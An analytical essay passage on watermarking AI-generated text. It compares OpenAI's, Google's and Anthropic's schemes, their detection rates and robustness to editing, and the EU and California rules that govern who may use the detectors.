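The new watermark is designed to avoid the main drawback of Aaronson's, in which the key fully determines the choice of each word. Xiang Li, a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania and the first author of OpenAI's technical report, explained the idea to China Science Daily with an example, in Fan (樊, 2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*. Suppose the model is equally likely to continue "The weather today is very" with "warm" or "cold". Half of all possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, the two words remain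 equally likely. Any one key makes one of the words more likely, which a detector can pick up, but both words can still appear.

Entropy measures how much freedom is left in such a choice. For a set of probabilities P, it is H(P) = −Σ p log p. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 70/30 choice has 0.88 bits, so the key in Li's example uses about 12% of the freedom. In Aaronson's scheme, the key uses all of it. textGrain lets OpenAI set in advance what percentage the key uses.

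Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, who also work at the University of Pennsylvania, restate the method from the technical report. At each step, the key sorts the vocabulary into a number of blocks and fills a table with random-looking numbers G, with one row for each block b and m columns j. The system then computes a second table, π, of the same shape, which distributes the probability of each block over the columns. Each row of π must add up to the model's own probability for that block, and each column must add up to 1/m. Among all tables that satisfy this, the system takes the one with the largest value of

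Σ π(b, j) G(b, j),

subject to the condition that

D(π ‖ P × 1/m) ≤ β H(P).

The system draws one column at random, uses the probabilities in that column to pick a block, and then picks a word within the block using the model's probabilities. The detector works out which numbers in G belonged to the chosen words and adds up their scores with a formula like Aaronson's.

The first sum favors putting probability where the key's numbers are high, which creates the signal. The requirement on the rows keeps the watermark fair on average, because each block's entries across the columns add up to the probability the model assigned to it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π departs from a table in which the column makes no difference to the word. It equals the average drop in entropy for a reader who knows the key and the column, and β is the largest share of the model's entropy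 that OpenAI allows the watermark to remove. At β = 0 the key has no effect on the text, and at β = 0.12 at least 88% of the entropy remains on average.

The budget also limits how much evidence a detector gets. In Li's example, a detector that knew which of the two words the key favoured would find that word 70% of the time in marked text and 50% in other text. It would need about 65 such choices to catch 80% of marked passages at a false positive rate of 1%. If the key always determined the word, seven choices would be enough, since unmarked text would match all seven less than 1% of the time.

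Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee prove more generally that textGrain is harder to detect than Aaronson's scheme. In their analysis, as the number of tokens n grows, the fraction of marks that survive editing shrinks like n^(−a) and the model's uncertainty about each word shrinks like n^(−b). Given a long enough text, a detector can find Aaronson's watermark whenever 2a + b is less than 1. For textGrain with a fixed number of columns, its default configuration, 2a + 2b must be less than 1. So in some lightly edited texts with very predictable wording, a detector could find Aaronson's watermark but not textGrain's.

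They trace the loss to textGrain's use of a limited number of columns rather than to its entropy budget. A simple watermark they construct uses the same amount of entropy and stays detectable where textGrain doesn't. They also show that OpenAI's method of adding up scores is less efficient than another test, whose miss rate would fall faster as texts get longer. These results concern very long texts and don't predict what happens at 400 tokens, but they suggest that OpenAI could catch more text with a better detector, without changing the watermark.

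Aaronson's method can also be adapted in other ways to give varied answers. On 2 December 2026, in *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French developer Mistral announced a watermark that keeps his way of choosing words but hides several sets of keys to preserve variety. Mistral reports detection rates of 91% to 95% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the rate OpenAI used in its published tests. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable because they depend on the length and type of text.

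### How well the detector works

OpenAI set its detector to a target false positive rate of 1%. Rijo reports that, at this setting, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of psychology passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of those of 400 tokens. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics, where there is less choice of wording. OpenAI said that textGrain did at least as well as the other methods it had tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures. OpenAI also tested one of its Astra models with the watermark on and, according to Fan, found no meaningful loss of performance on standard benchmarks.

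Editing reduces detection very quickly. Fan gives these results for passages of 400 tokens in which OpenAI replaced some of the words with synonyms:

| Share of words replaced | Detection rate |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

The fall is steep partly because each replacement changes more than one score. If the watermark computes its numbers from the two preceding tokens, a new word changes its own score and those of the next two tokens. Replacing a tenth of the words at random would then leave 0.9³, or 73%, of the scores intact, and replacing a quarter would leave 42%.

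These passages are short, though, and a 1,500-word student essay has about 2,000 tokens. If the scores follow a bell curve and the signal grows with the square root of the length, a rough estimate is that the detector would still catch about three in four essays of that length with a quarter of their words replaced. This is probably too optimistic, because by the same rule detection should have risen from 80% at 200 tokens to 98% at 400, and it reached only 95% in OpenAI's test. Still, a student who swaps a few words in a long essay can't assume the detection rate will be as low as 17%.

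Suppose a university checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, and 200 of them carry OpenAI's watermark. At an 80% detection rate, the detector flags 160 of the watermarked passages, and at a 1% false positive rate, it flags 8 of the other 800. About 95% of the flags are correct, compared with 42% for OpenAI's 2023 classifier. If students edited their texts so much that the detector caught only 17% of the watermarked passages, 81% of the flags would still be correct. Editing therefore mostly lets people escape detection and does little to shift blame onto innocent students.

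Fewer passages carry this watermark than were written by AI, because text from other companies' models and ChatGPT text from outside the EU don't have it. If only 2% of the passages carried OpenAI's watermark, 62% of the flags would be correct.

However high the percentage is, the detector will still falsely flag about 10 of every 1,000 honest students who submit one passage each, and each of those 10 faces an accusation backed by a respectable statistic. Checking a second passage helps more here than it does with a style-based detector, because a false match with a watermark key depends on the particular words, not the student's style. The chance that two separate passages by an honest student both match is about 1 in 10,000, provided neither quotes ChatGPT.

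Li told Fan that a watermark is a starting point for checking where a text came from, but can't show how much of the text a human wrote. This is the stigma problem again, and none of OpenAI's new figures are relevant to it.

### How the reasons of 2024 hold up

OpenAI's new results confirm that its watermark is easy to remove. They are worse than its 2024 description suggested, because the older watermark was supposed to withstand local changes like replacing a tenth of the words. Both accounts could be true, since OpenAI may have tested the older watermark on longer texts, and the key had more influence in that version.

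Ease of removal was not a very good reason to keep the detector private, since people can usually remove a watermark without a detector, as Milis and colleagues found. It is a better reason to doubt that watermarking is worthwhile at all. But a watermark that careful cheats can remove would still help catch the many people who paste in an answer unchanged. According to the Journal, some OpenAI employees who supported a release similarly argued that the tool's drawbacks were small next to the good it could do.

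Ease of removal was as real a weakness in October 2026 as in August 2024, but OpenAI launched the watermark anyway, so it cannot have been an absolute obstacle. OpenAI may have sincerely believed in 2024 that a fragile watermark brought more trouble than benefit, then changed its decision because a legal duty made it worse to have none. But in that case the company was weighing advantages against disadvantages, and the threatened loss of users should be counted among the disadvantages.

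The stigma argument fits the launch less well. If watermarking burdens people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language, the EU is an odd place to start, because most people there who write in English are not native speakers. Limiting the detector to approved researchers does protect these writers for now, since teachers and employers can't run it. But OpenAI could have launched the watermark with the same restriction in 2024.

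In 2026 OpenAI gave the detector's errors as a third reason for keeping it closed. OpenAI can partly control these errors. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, it could use a higher threshold to reduce the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% and still catch about 80% of unedited passages of 400 tokens. It could also refuse to judge short passages. Missed watermarks are harder to avoid, and some users would surely take "no watermark found" as proof that a human wrote the text. A clear warning would reduce that danger, which also exists with the style-based detectors that anyone can use today.

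None of these reasons explains why the watermark is on by default only in the EU. OpenAI said the regional approach "gives us room to learn from real-world use and feedback" (quoted in Reece, 2026). That is a reason to start with a limited group of users, but not to choose the EU in particular. The technology evidently works elsewhere, because API customers worldwide could switch it on from the first day. The technical evidence also gives no particular reason to limit the default to the EU. Li said that settings tuned for English would need adjusting for Chinese. If the same is true of other languages, the EU, with its 24 official languages, is a harder place to start than the United States.

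The obvious explanation is that OpenAI did only what EU law required, possibly because it feared losing users. The law also binds its competitors in the EU, but elsewhere they can leave their text unmarked, which is the situation that nearly 30% of users objected to in the 2023 survey. This explanation has since become somewhat less convincing because, as Reece points out, Anthropic chose to watermark text globally, so anyone who left ChatGPT for Claude to avoid watermarks would still get them.

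The regional launch will also give OpenAI better evidence than a survey could. If many users really object to watermarks, ChatGPT use in the EU should fall relative to use elsewhere once the watermark is on. If OpenAI finds no such drop, the 2023 survey will no longer be much of a reason to leave the watermark off elsewhere.

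## Google and Anthropic mark text but limit who can check it

Google had been watermarking Gemini's text for about two years when OpenAI announced textGrain. Anthropic adopted a version of Google's method for its Claude models in August 2026. Both companies mark text far beyond the EU, which OpenAI doesn't do by default. But neither Google nor Anthropic lets the general public check a passage for the mark.

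### How the tournament leaves a signal

SynthID-Text picks each token through a knockout tournament, using scores of 0 or 1 that depend on the secret key and the preceding tokens. Even a tournament with one match leaves a trace, because it makes higher-scoring tokens more likely to appear. Suppose Gemini is equally likely to write "grey" or "overcast" next. The system draws two candidates from the model's probabilities, and half the time it gets one of each. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" scores 0, "grey" wins all of those matches, and its chance of appearing rises from 50% to 75%. In another sentence, "overcast" is just as likely to have the higher score, and if the scores are equal, the probabilities stay the same.

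In general, one round changes a word's probability from p to

p(1 + g − G),

where g is the word's own score and G is the average score of all possible words, weighted by their probabilities. Averaged over all keys, g and G are both 1/2, so the word keeps its original probability. This holds only when each match has exactly two candidates. Dathathri and colleagues also describe larger matches, which give a stronger mark but distort the model's word choices, and Google chose the undistorted version for Gemini.

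After one round, the chosen word has an average score of 0.5 + (1 − C)/4, where C is the chance that two independent draws from the model's probabilities give the same word. If only one word is possible, C is 1 and the average stays at 0.5, as in unmarked text. If two words are equally likely, the average is 0.625. Over 200 such choices, unmarked text would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so a detector that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked passages would catch nearly 90% of marked ones.

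Many words in real sentences have no good alternative, so Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, each with its own scoring function. Later rounds add less evidence because earlier ones leave less freedom to choose between words. Once "grey" has a 75% chance, for example, the next round produces an average score of only 0.594. Running all 30 rounds literally would require more than a billion candidates per token, but applying the formula above 30 times to the list of probabilities gives the same result. On a small open Google model, this made generation 0.57% slower.

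SynthID-Text was easier to detect than Aaronson's scheme in text of the same length, especially when the model had little choice of words. It also kept more variety between answers to the same prompt.

A detector still has to turn the scores into a verdict. One of the options in Google's paper is a Bayesian detector, which learns from examples. *TextSeal* (2026), which presents another watermark, avoids that option because a false positive could amount to a wrongful accusation. Instead, it adds up the N scores in a passage to get a total S, and computes

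Z = (S − Nμ) / (σ√N),

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of a single score in unmarked text. Z is the number of standard deviations by which the passage exceeds what chance would produce. A developer who uses this method can choose the false positive rate in advance, and could publish it without revealing anything about the key.

### The test on Gemini's users

Before adopting the watermark, Google tested whether it made Gemini's answers worse. It sent a random share of queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The watermarked model's thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher and its thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, both well within what chance would produce. In a smaller experiment, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions side by side and found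 no significant difference in correctness, helpfulness or three other qualities.

When Anthropic adopted the method, 404 Media, a technology news site, objected that "grey" and "overcast" are different words and that a human author might have reasons to prefer one. That is true, but an unmarked language model also chooses between such words at random, so this is an objection to letting a language model write the text.

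### Who can check Gemini's text

Google published SynthID-Text's code but not Gemini's keys, so outsiders can't check Gemini's text by themselves. For a time, some could check it through a web portal that Google announced in May 2025 in *SynthID Detector*. The portal accepted text, images and audio, and was open to early testers, with a waiting list for journalists, media professionals and researchers. Google had opened it to everyone by October 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). But the public version handles only images, video and audio, and Google DeepMind gives no reason on its SynthID page for leaving out text. One plausible reason is that Google's image detector is far more reliable than any published text detector is on short or edited passages.

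Google's own staff were at first wrong about which text carries the mark. In the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, the maker of a small European game asked whether text from Gemini's programming interface (API) was watermarked, since EU rules might let the game rely on Google's marking. A Google staff member replied that it wasn't, but checked with the team and on 19 August 2026 corrected the answer to say that it was. According to a later reply, Google doesn't publish when each model started carrying the mark, and no public or self-service tool can check text from the API. Google was adding text support to a cloud detection service but had no release date to share.

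Outsiders without the key can sometimes find out whether a service watermarks its text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that query a model and check its answers for the regularities a watermark causes. The tests detected SynthID-Text on an open model that the researchers had watermarked, but found no evidence of it on the API for Gemini 1.5 Flash. This agreed with Google's statement at the time that it marked text only in the Gemini app and on the website. Google therefore apparently extended the mark to its API between late 2024 and August 2026, so quietly that its own forum staff didn't know. Such a test could also settle whether ChatGPT's text in Europe now carries textGrain, though a teacher couldn't use it to check whether a particular essay came from ChatGPT.

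### Anthropic's watermark and its detector

On 11 August 2026, Android Authority's *Claude will hide a watermark in your AI-written text* reported that Anthropic's new Claude models would mark their text worldwide and that older ones would follow. The EU had given existing models until 2 December to comply, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*. By early December, Anthropic listed models as old as Claude Opus 3 as marked. On six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes settings such as temperature, which controls how varied the model's word choices are. Claude also attaches C2PA metadata, which anyone can read, to the images and other supported files it creates.

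Anthropic said it was marking text to comply with EU law, and doing so worldwide because "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region." The United Nations University (UNU) points out that the law did not require worldwide marking. Sebastian Raschka, a machine-learning researcher, noted that the system adds the mark while generating text and the model needs no retraining, and asked why Anthropic couldn't limit the mark to EU users. OpenAI did roughly that two months later.

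Limiting watermarks to Europe may be harder for Anthropic than Raschka's question suggests. A company in Texas can use Claude to write for customers in Spain, and a rule based on account location would miss that text. OpenAI avoided the problem by letting API customers decide for themselves. Still, Anthropic's wording suggests that it might stop marking text outside Europe if it could reliably tell the regions apart, so its worldwide marking is weak evidence of a commitment to watermarks.

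The detector has taken longer than Anthropic first suggested. The Next Web's *An AI-written article needs no label. Your proofread email gets one* (2026) reports that Anthropic told Business Insider it would release a free detection API so that anyone could check. On 14 August, Anthropic said the API was coming "soon". *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026), published on 20 November, reports that most people still had no way to test for the mark. In early December the detector was still in private preview, open only to approved organisations. Anthropic says it plans to widen access over time but gives no date.

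Anthropic says on its support page that these organisations get access because EU law and the EU code require it, but it doesn't explain there why everyone else has to wait. OpenAI at least gave missed watermarks and false positives as reasons, which outsiders can compare with its test results.

### What the mark picks up

Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark, like others, is weaker on short texts, facts and code. Much of the public argument, however, was about people who use Claude only to help with their own writing. Axios warned that press officers who used Claude to clean up or translate a press release could add an AI signature to it.

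This is mostly wrong for proofreading. When Claude copies out someone's paragraph and corrects the commas, the next word is nearly always certain, so C is close to 1 and the scores stay close to those of unmarked text. Anthropic also says that the few corrections may leave too little for a detector to find. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so a Polish researcher who has it translate her own article gets back a fully marked text. GeekWire, a technology news site, makes the same complaint about summaries, which come back marked even if every idea in them is the user's. People who use Claude for translations or summaries face the same stigma that OpenAI cited in 2024 as a reason against watermarking.

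Anthropic expects the mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. In Dathathri and colleagues' experiments, each token's scores depended on that token and the four before it, so changing one token can spoil the scores of five. If an editor replaced a tenth of the tokens at random, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the scores would survive, and the detector would need about three times as much text to reach the same confidence. If the editor replaced a quarter, only 24% would survive, and it would need about 18 times as much. Anthropic hasn't said how many tokens its version uses. If the number is similar, light editing would hide the mark in a paragraph but could still leave plenty of evidence in a report.

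Anthropic has published no error rates, so nobody outside the company can say how long that report would have to be. According to The Next Web, the news site Ars Technica asked Anthropic for test results on false positives and missed marks, and received a statement that didn't address them. Without the false positive rate, even organisations with access to the detector can't work out how likely a flag is to be correct.

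### Complaints and removal tools

Anthropic's announcement angered many of its users. *Watermarks, Watermarks Everywhere, and not a Stop to Think?* (Edwards, 2026) describes complaints from small businesses, Reddit users and fiction writers. The writers feared for their reputations if a detector found the mark in work that Claude had only helped with. Edwards, a law professor, considers Anthropic's approach a reasonable attempt to comply and thinks the main problem is what other people will infer from a mark. Some developers supported the watermark. Donn Felker, quoted in The Next Web, argued that it helps AI companies avoid training models on their own output.

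The investor Bill Gurley objected that Anthropic would be "judge, jury, and prosecutor" if it alone could read the mark. The private preview only partly addresses this objection. If an approved newspaper reports that an author's essay carries Claude's mark, the author can't repeat the test, try it on other essays or find out how often the test is wrong. A public detector would expose more people to accusations, but it would also let authors check their work before publishing and dispute a result afterwards.

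Tools advertised as removing the watermark appeared within days. SC Media's *Market for AI watermark removal tools emerges after Anthropic’s Claude update* (2026) mentions a GitHub project that over 4,500 users have starred, or bookmarked. Many of the tools strip metadata or hidden characters, which can't affect a watermark that consists only of word choices. Guillaume Meyer, who made one of the best-known tools, admitted that it couldn't yet remove that kind of mark. Without a detector, nobody outside Anthropic could check whether any of the tools worked.

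The closed detector therefore made evasion harder for ordinary users, who couldn't tell whether a removal tool worked. It hinders a competent programmer much less, because Google has published the SynthID-Text code. A programmer can watermark an open model's text with their own key, run a removal tool on it and check whether the watermark survives. A tool that rewrites enough words will damage the watermark whatever the key is. Anthropic's settings may differ from Google's, so the test would be approximate, but it would quickly rule out tools that only delete hidden characters.

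### How the three companies compare

| | Google | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started marking text | 2024, before EU law required it | August 2026, when the EU rules took effect | October 2026, after they took effect |
| Marks text outside the EU | Yes | Yes | Only if an API customer turns it on |
| Who can check text | No public tool | Approved bodies and some businesses | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
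| Error rates for text | Published for open models | None published | Published for its own watermark |

A company's willingness to watermark text is a poor guide to how open it will be about detection. Google has the best record on marking text but the worst on giving the public access to a text detector, although it may give regulators private access. OpenAI marks the least text but has told the public the most about how well its detector works.

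Errors don't fully explain why all three keep their text detectors closed, because a public service could decline to judge uncertain passages. Dathathri and colleagues tested a detector that does this. On the passages it judged, it caught 95% of marked texts with a false positive rate of 1%.

### Whether marking drives users away

Gemini became popular despite its text watermark, which seems at first to refute the fear that held OpenAI back. Gemini had carried the watermark for about two years when MIDiA Research's *Do watermarks spell the end of AI content proliferation?* reported a consumer survey from the second quarter of 2026. About 40% of consumers used Gemini, compared with 50% for ChatGPT, which had no text watermark, and 10% for Claude, which didn't have one yet either.

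But probably few of these people knew about the watermark. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) notes that many people were upset with Anthropic even though Google was apparently already doing something similar. Edwards finds it strange that Google escaped such a backlash. One likely reason is that students who used Gemini had little to fear from a mark that no teacher could read. The experiment with 20 million responses doesn't show whether people would stay with a chatbot that could expose them, because it compared the quality of answers.

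Losing some chatbot users would also hurt Google less than OpenAI or Anthropic, because Google earns most of its money from advertising and builds Gemini into products people already use, such as Search and Chrome. Its example shows that a watermark need not hurt business when hardly anyone knows about it or can check for it, though a public detector might. Google has never offered a public detector for text.

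Claude is a better test because its users heard about the watermark and some threatened to leave. TechRadar's *‘New models will mark AI-generated content from day one’* quoted a prediction that Claude was about to start "hemorrhaging customers". MIDiA's figures are too early to test that prediction, and new models and prices would also affect Claude's popularity later. The clearest evidence might come from businesses that use Claude through the API to write for customers outside Europe, because they can switch to OpenAI, whose API leaves the watermark off by default.

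## When European and Californian law allows a detector to be restricted

Since August 2026, laws in the European Union and California have required AI companies to offer detection tools, so the companies no longer decide alone who can use their detectors. Both laws favour free public detectors for images, audio and video. For text, the EU requires a detector but lets companies restrict it under certain conditions, while California doesn't require one.

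### Article 50(2) and the Code of Practice

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems for generating text, images, audio or video to ensure that the output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Their methods must be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable (able to work with other companies' tools), as far as is technically feasible. The article doesn't specify who must be able to detect the marks, so a company could argue that its text is "detectable" even if only the company and a regulator can check it.

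The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* fills this gap. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office, wrote the Code, which came out on 10 June 2026. Signing it is voluntary, and according to the European Commission's explanatory page of the same title, it creates no duties beyond those in the Act.

The European Commission (2026) counted about 190 signatories of the Code by the end of July and 266 by 18 November. Of the 266, 103 had signed the section for AI providers, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Midjourney and xAI, the developer of Grok, are not on the list. Companies that don't sign must still obey Article 50(2) and show in some other way that they do. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, mentions fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. She also points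 out that signing doesn't guarantee compliance, because the authorities make the final assessment. OpenAI could therefore follow the Code fully and still lose a case about its text detector.

For most kinds of content, the Code requires both signed metadata and a hidden watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, which signatories must apply to free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 words). This threshold is demanding, since OpenAI's detector missed about a fifth of unedited passages of that length. Bontcheva and colleagues expected such problems and allowed companies to restrict access to text detectors to compensate.

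The rules took effect in stages:

- 2 August 2026: Article 50(2) began to apply to systems new to the EU market.
- 2 December 2026: it began to apply to systems that were on the market before August. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, had given them four extra months.
- 2 February 2027: signatories must have made their watermark detectors interoperable.

Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, takes the August date to cover every model launched after it. If she is right, OpenAI was late for any model it launched between that date and October, when it announced its text watermark. But the Act refers to AI systems, and OpenAI could reply that ChatGPT is one system that had been on the market for years.

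### The Code's conditions for closing a detector

Under Measure 2.1 of the Code, a detector must be open to the general public if the public may see the system's output. A company may limit access to a smaller group only if nobody outside that group is likely to see the output, as with some professional tools. The Code makes a separate exception, with three conditions, for watermarks in free-form text.

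1. The company may restrict the detector only "to the extent that" it is less reliable and robust than other detectors and may give misleading or low-confidence results.
2. Verified experts with a legitimate need must still get access, free and without a limit on the number of requests. The Code lists regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions and civil society organisations, as well as trusted flaggers, which are bodies that report illegal content to platforms.
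3. The restriction must end once more reliable and robust methods have become the state of the art.

A company may also retire any detector if it offers a replacement that works at least as well and can read the old marks. If it stops without a replacement, for example because it goes out of business, it must give the detector to the authorities. The public could then lose access, but the authorities could still read the old marks. These rules would probably not have stopped OpenAI from withdrawing its classifier in 2023, because that tool judged style and read no marks. The Code calls such tools forensic detectors and treats them as optional.

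Developers have given several reasons for withholding text detectors. Under the Code, a detector's errors can justify denying the public access, but fear of evasion alone can't. The Code has no exception for a company that fears losing customers.

The Code is less clear about OpenAI's 2024 concern over stigma, which comes from correct flags on text that AI only polished. If such flags count as "misleading", improving detectors will never remove the reason for restricting them, because better detectors would produce more of these flags. The third condition makes more sense if "misleading" refers only to wrong or uncertain results.

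The Code also doesn't specify how high an error rate justifies a restriction or how good a method must be to end one, although signatories must measure their error rates and keep them low. A company that wants to keep its text detector closed therefore has an incentive to let it stay mediocre. The Code (Bontcheva et al.) partly counters this by requiring reliability in line with the state of the art, so one company's progress can raise the standard for all of them. Mistral's newly announced watermark might raise it if its results hold up on other companies' text.

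### How OpenAI's and Anthropic's detectors fare

OpenAI says it keeps its text detector off the public web because the detector could miss watermarks or produce false positives. This reason closely matches the Code's first condition, and OpenAI's published results support it for short or edited passages.

The case for restricting the detector is much weaker for long passages. OpenAI's detection rates for 200 and 400 tokens imply that the watermark's signal grows by about a quarter each time a passage doubles in length. If that continues, and the scores follow a bell curve, the detector could catch about 99% of unedited passages of 1,600 tokens (some 1,200 words) while wrongly flagging only one human text in 10,000. This estimate is rough and comes from psychology passages, where the watermark is easier to detect than in mathematics. But it suggests that OpenAI could offer a public service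 that judges only long texts.

Whether the Code requires OpenAI to do so depends on the words "to the extent that". OpenAI could argue that they apply to the detector as a whole, which people can still easily evade by editing the text. On a stricter reading, a company may restrict a detector only for the kinds of text where it is unreliable. The stricter reading fits the words better, but no authority seems to have ruled on the question yet.

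OpenAI says its programme for expert access "starts with researchers", though it also accepts applications from expert organisations. The Code gives journalists, fact-checkers and police the same claim to access as researchers, so OpenAI would need to approve them too.

Anthropic's list of eligible organisations closely follows the Code's, so the company does well on the second condition. The first is harder to assess because Anthropic hasn't published its text detector's error rates or a specific reason for excluding the public. Journalists therefore can't tell whether the restriction is justified, though regulators can ask for the test results.

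Anthropic may also have been late. *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* (Southern, 2026) reported on 11 August that the company had not yet published its detection tools. The Code requires a system launched after 2 August to have a detector from the start. Anthropic would have met that requirement only if it had already given the listed experts private access. Google signed the same commitments, and its public detector doesn't cover text, so it too must give those experts another way to check Gemini's text.

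On 2 December, the day the grace period for older systems ended, Byrne reported in EUobserver that big technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had generated a text. Aaronson had reason to be both "gratified" by the law and "disappointed" by the lack of effective public detectors, because the law led companies to mark their text but the Code allowed them to keep the public from checking it. OpenAI and Anthropic already have detectors, so the public lacks access partly because the companies choose to restrict them, as the Code permits.

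### Whether detectors should be public by default

Paul Friedl argues in Verfassungsblog that the Code allows too much access in the cases that matter most. He says it makes public access the default for photos, video and audio, where determined deceivers have the most to gain, and reserves restricted access for text. He bases his argument on the detection dilemma, and adds that convincing fakes are now cheap to make but still difficult and expensive to detect.

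He also objects that deceivers can strip out marks or use AI systems that never add them, so he would like large AI companies to share responsibility for building forensic detectors. This objection weakens his first one, because if a deceiver uses a model without a watermark, it doesn't matter who can read other companies' watermarks. Public access is a danger mainly when deceivers need a commercial system that marks its output, perhaps because no unmarked model makes equally convincing video.

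The case for public access is that people often have to judge content themselves. Ball calls the EU's approach "Machine-Only Transparency" and describes a friend who receives a marked image in a group chat and learns nothing from the mark. A fact-checker with special access might expose the image two days later, but by then the friend may have forwarded it.

Readers can have even less information about whether text is AI-written. The AI Act requires visible labels on some AI-written text about matters of public interest, but exempts text that has had human review or editorial control if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. As Stan notes, a fully AI-written article can therefore appear without a label. The only sign of AI may then be a hidden watermark, which readers have no tool to detect.

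Experiments are needed to show how much a public detector would help people who fake images and video. Milis and colleagues found that a yes-or-no detector helped attackers only a little, but they tested text. The Code encourages companies to limit the number of queries, which would slow down someone who tests one version after another but still let ordinary users in. On present evidence, this seems a better first step than closing image detectors to the public, though a similar experiment on video could change that.

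Friedl proposes a permanent forum, led by regulators, in which AI companies, platforms and others would regularly reconsider who should have access. The Code has only an optional task force, and the Commission plans to review the Code at least every two years. More frequent reviews would suit the field better because the evidence changes so quickly. In June 2026, for example, Bontcheva and colleagues judged forensic detectors too immature to meet the Act's requirements. That judgement already looks out of date for unedited text, though not for disguised text, given how well Pangram and GPTZero did in Epoch AI's test that month.

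### Checking many companies' watermarks

Even if every company opened its detector, readers would have to know which one to use. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies offering the same open model, each with its own watermark key. Someone who finds a suspicious post would have to check it with a hundred detectors.

This would also produce more false positives. If each of 100 detectors has a false positive rate of 1% and their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one flags a human-written text is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. With a rate of 0.1%, the chance is still almost 10%.

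The Code's interoperability deadline is meant to solve Hof's problem. By 2 February 2027, signatories must adopt at least one of these solutions:

- a standard access method that sends a query to the relevant detectors
- a publicly readable signpost in the content that names the right detector
- a shared detector run by a group of companies
- another method that works about as well.

A signpost avoids the extra errors because the reader needs only one detector. But it would be a strange choice for plain text. If anyone could read a signpost to Anthropic's detector, anyone could tell that Claude was probably involved, and restricting the detector would achieve little. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a law firm's summary, notes that an earlier draft required a publicly readable watermark in audio, images and video. The final Code makes that watermark one option among several.

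The other solutions can work with restricted access, since a shared service could reject text queries from people without approval. The February deadline therefore may not give the public a way to check text.

### California's AI Transparency Act

The California AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI system is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.2* requires them to offer a free public tool that lets people assess whether the company's own AI created or altered an image, video or audio clip. People must be able to upload a file or give a link, and other software must be able to use the tool automatically. The tool must show any information it finds about the content's origin, but not information that could identify the user who made it.

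The law was due to take effect on 1 January 2026, but the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed it to 2 August, the same day as the EU's rules. From 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to detect and display provenance data that follows common standards, and bars them from knowingly removing it where they can avoid doing so. From 2028, it requires makers of new cameras and phones to let users embed such data in what they record.

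The two systems treat a developer's possible reasons for restricting a detector quite differently:

| Concern | EU Code | California |
|---|---|---|
| The detector makes mistakes | The company may restrict it for free-form text | No exception |
| Access could help attackers | The company may use security measures such as query limits | The company may set reasonable limits against "demonstrable risks" to its AI system's security or integrity |
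| The detector is expensive to run | Companies with fewer than 1,000,000 monthly users may charge heavy users | Always free, but smaller companies are exempt |
| People upload private material | The company must delete it right after the check | The company may keep it only as long as the law's requirements make necessary |

The word "demonstrable" makes California's exception fairly narrow, because a company needs evidence of a risk. Helping people evade a detector may not count as such a risk, because the exception protects the security and integrity of the AI system that generates the content. Someone who removes a watermark from a finished picture doesn't necessarily threaten that system.

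The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) doesn't require a text detector, although its definition of generative AI includes systems that write text. The Act gives no reason for this. One likely reason is that it relies on provenance data, which a file can carry but plain text can't, except through a watermark. The bill dates from January 2024, before Google published SynthID-Text, so text watermarks were much less established than they are now.

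An article by Anda Bologa of CEPA, a think tank, points to another possible reason. A fake recording or photograph misleads people into thinking an event happened, whereas a watermark in text may reveal only that the writer needed help with English. That is a good argument for dealing with images first, but a less convincing one for leaving text out entirely, since AI can also write fake reviews or news reports. CEPA notes that China requires both visible and hidden labels on AI-generated text.

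### Compliance and enforcement

Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked for the required tools in August 2026. They examined 13 companies that appeared to have enough users for California's law to apply. Seven seemed to have no dedicated public detector. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images made by its own AI.

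The seven missing detectors look like breaches of California's law. The weak ones may not be, because the law sets no minimum detection rate and only requires companies to collect users' feedback and use it when they try to improve the tool. California therefore guarantees access to image detectors but not their quality. The EU Code requires good detectors, but for text it accepts poor reliability as a reason to restrict access.

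California's penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a missing detector counts as one violation a day, a company would owe about $1.8 million a year, which is little for a large AI developer. Only the state attorney general and city or county lawyers can sue for these penalties, so a person harmed by a fake can't.

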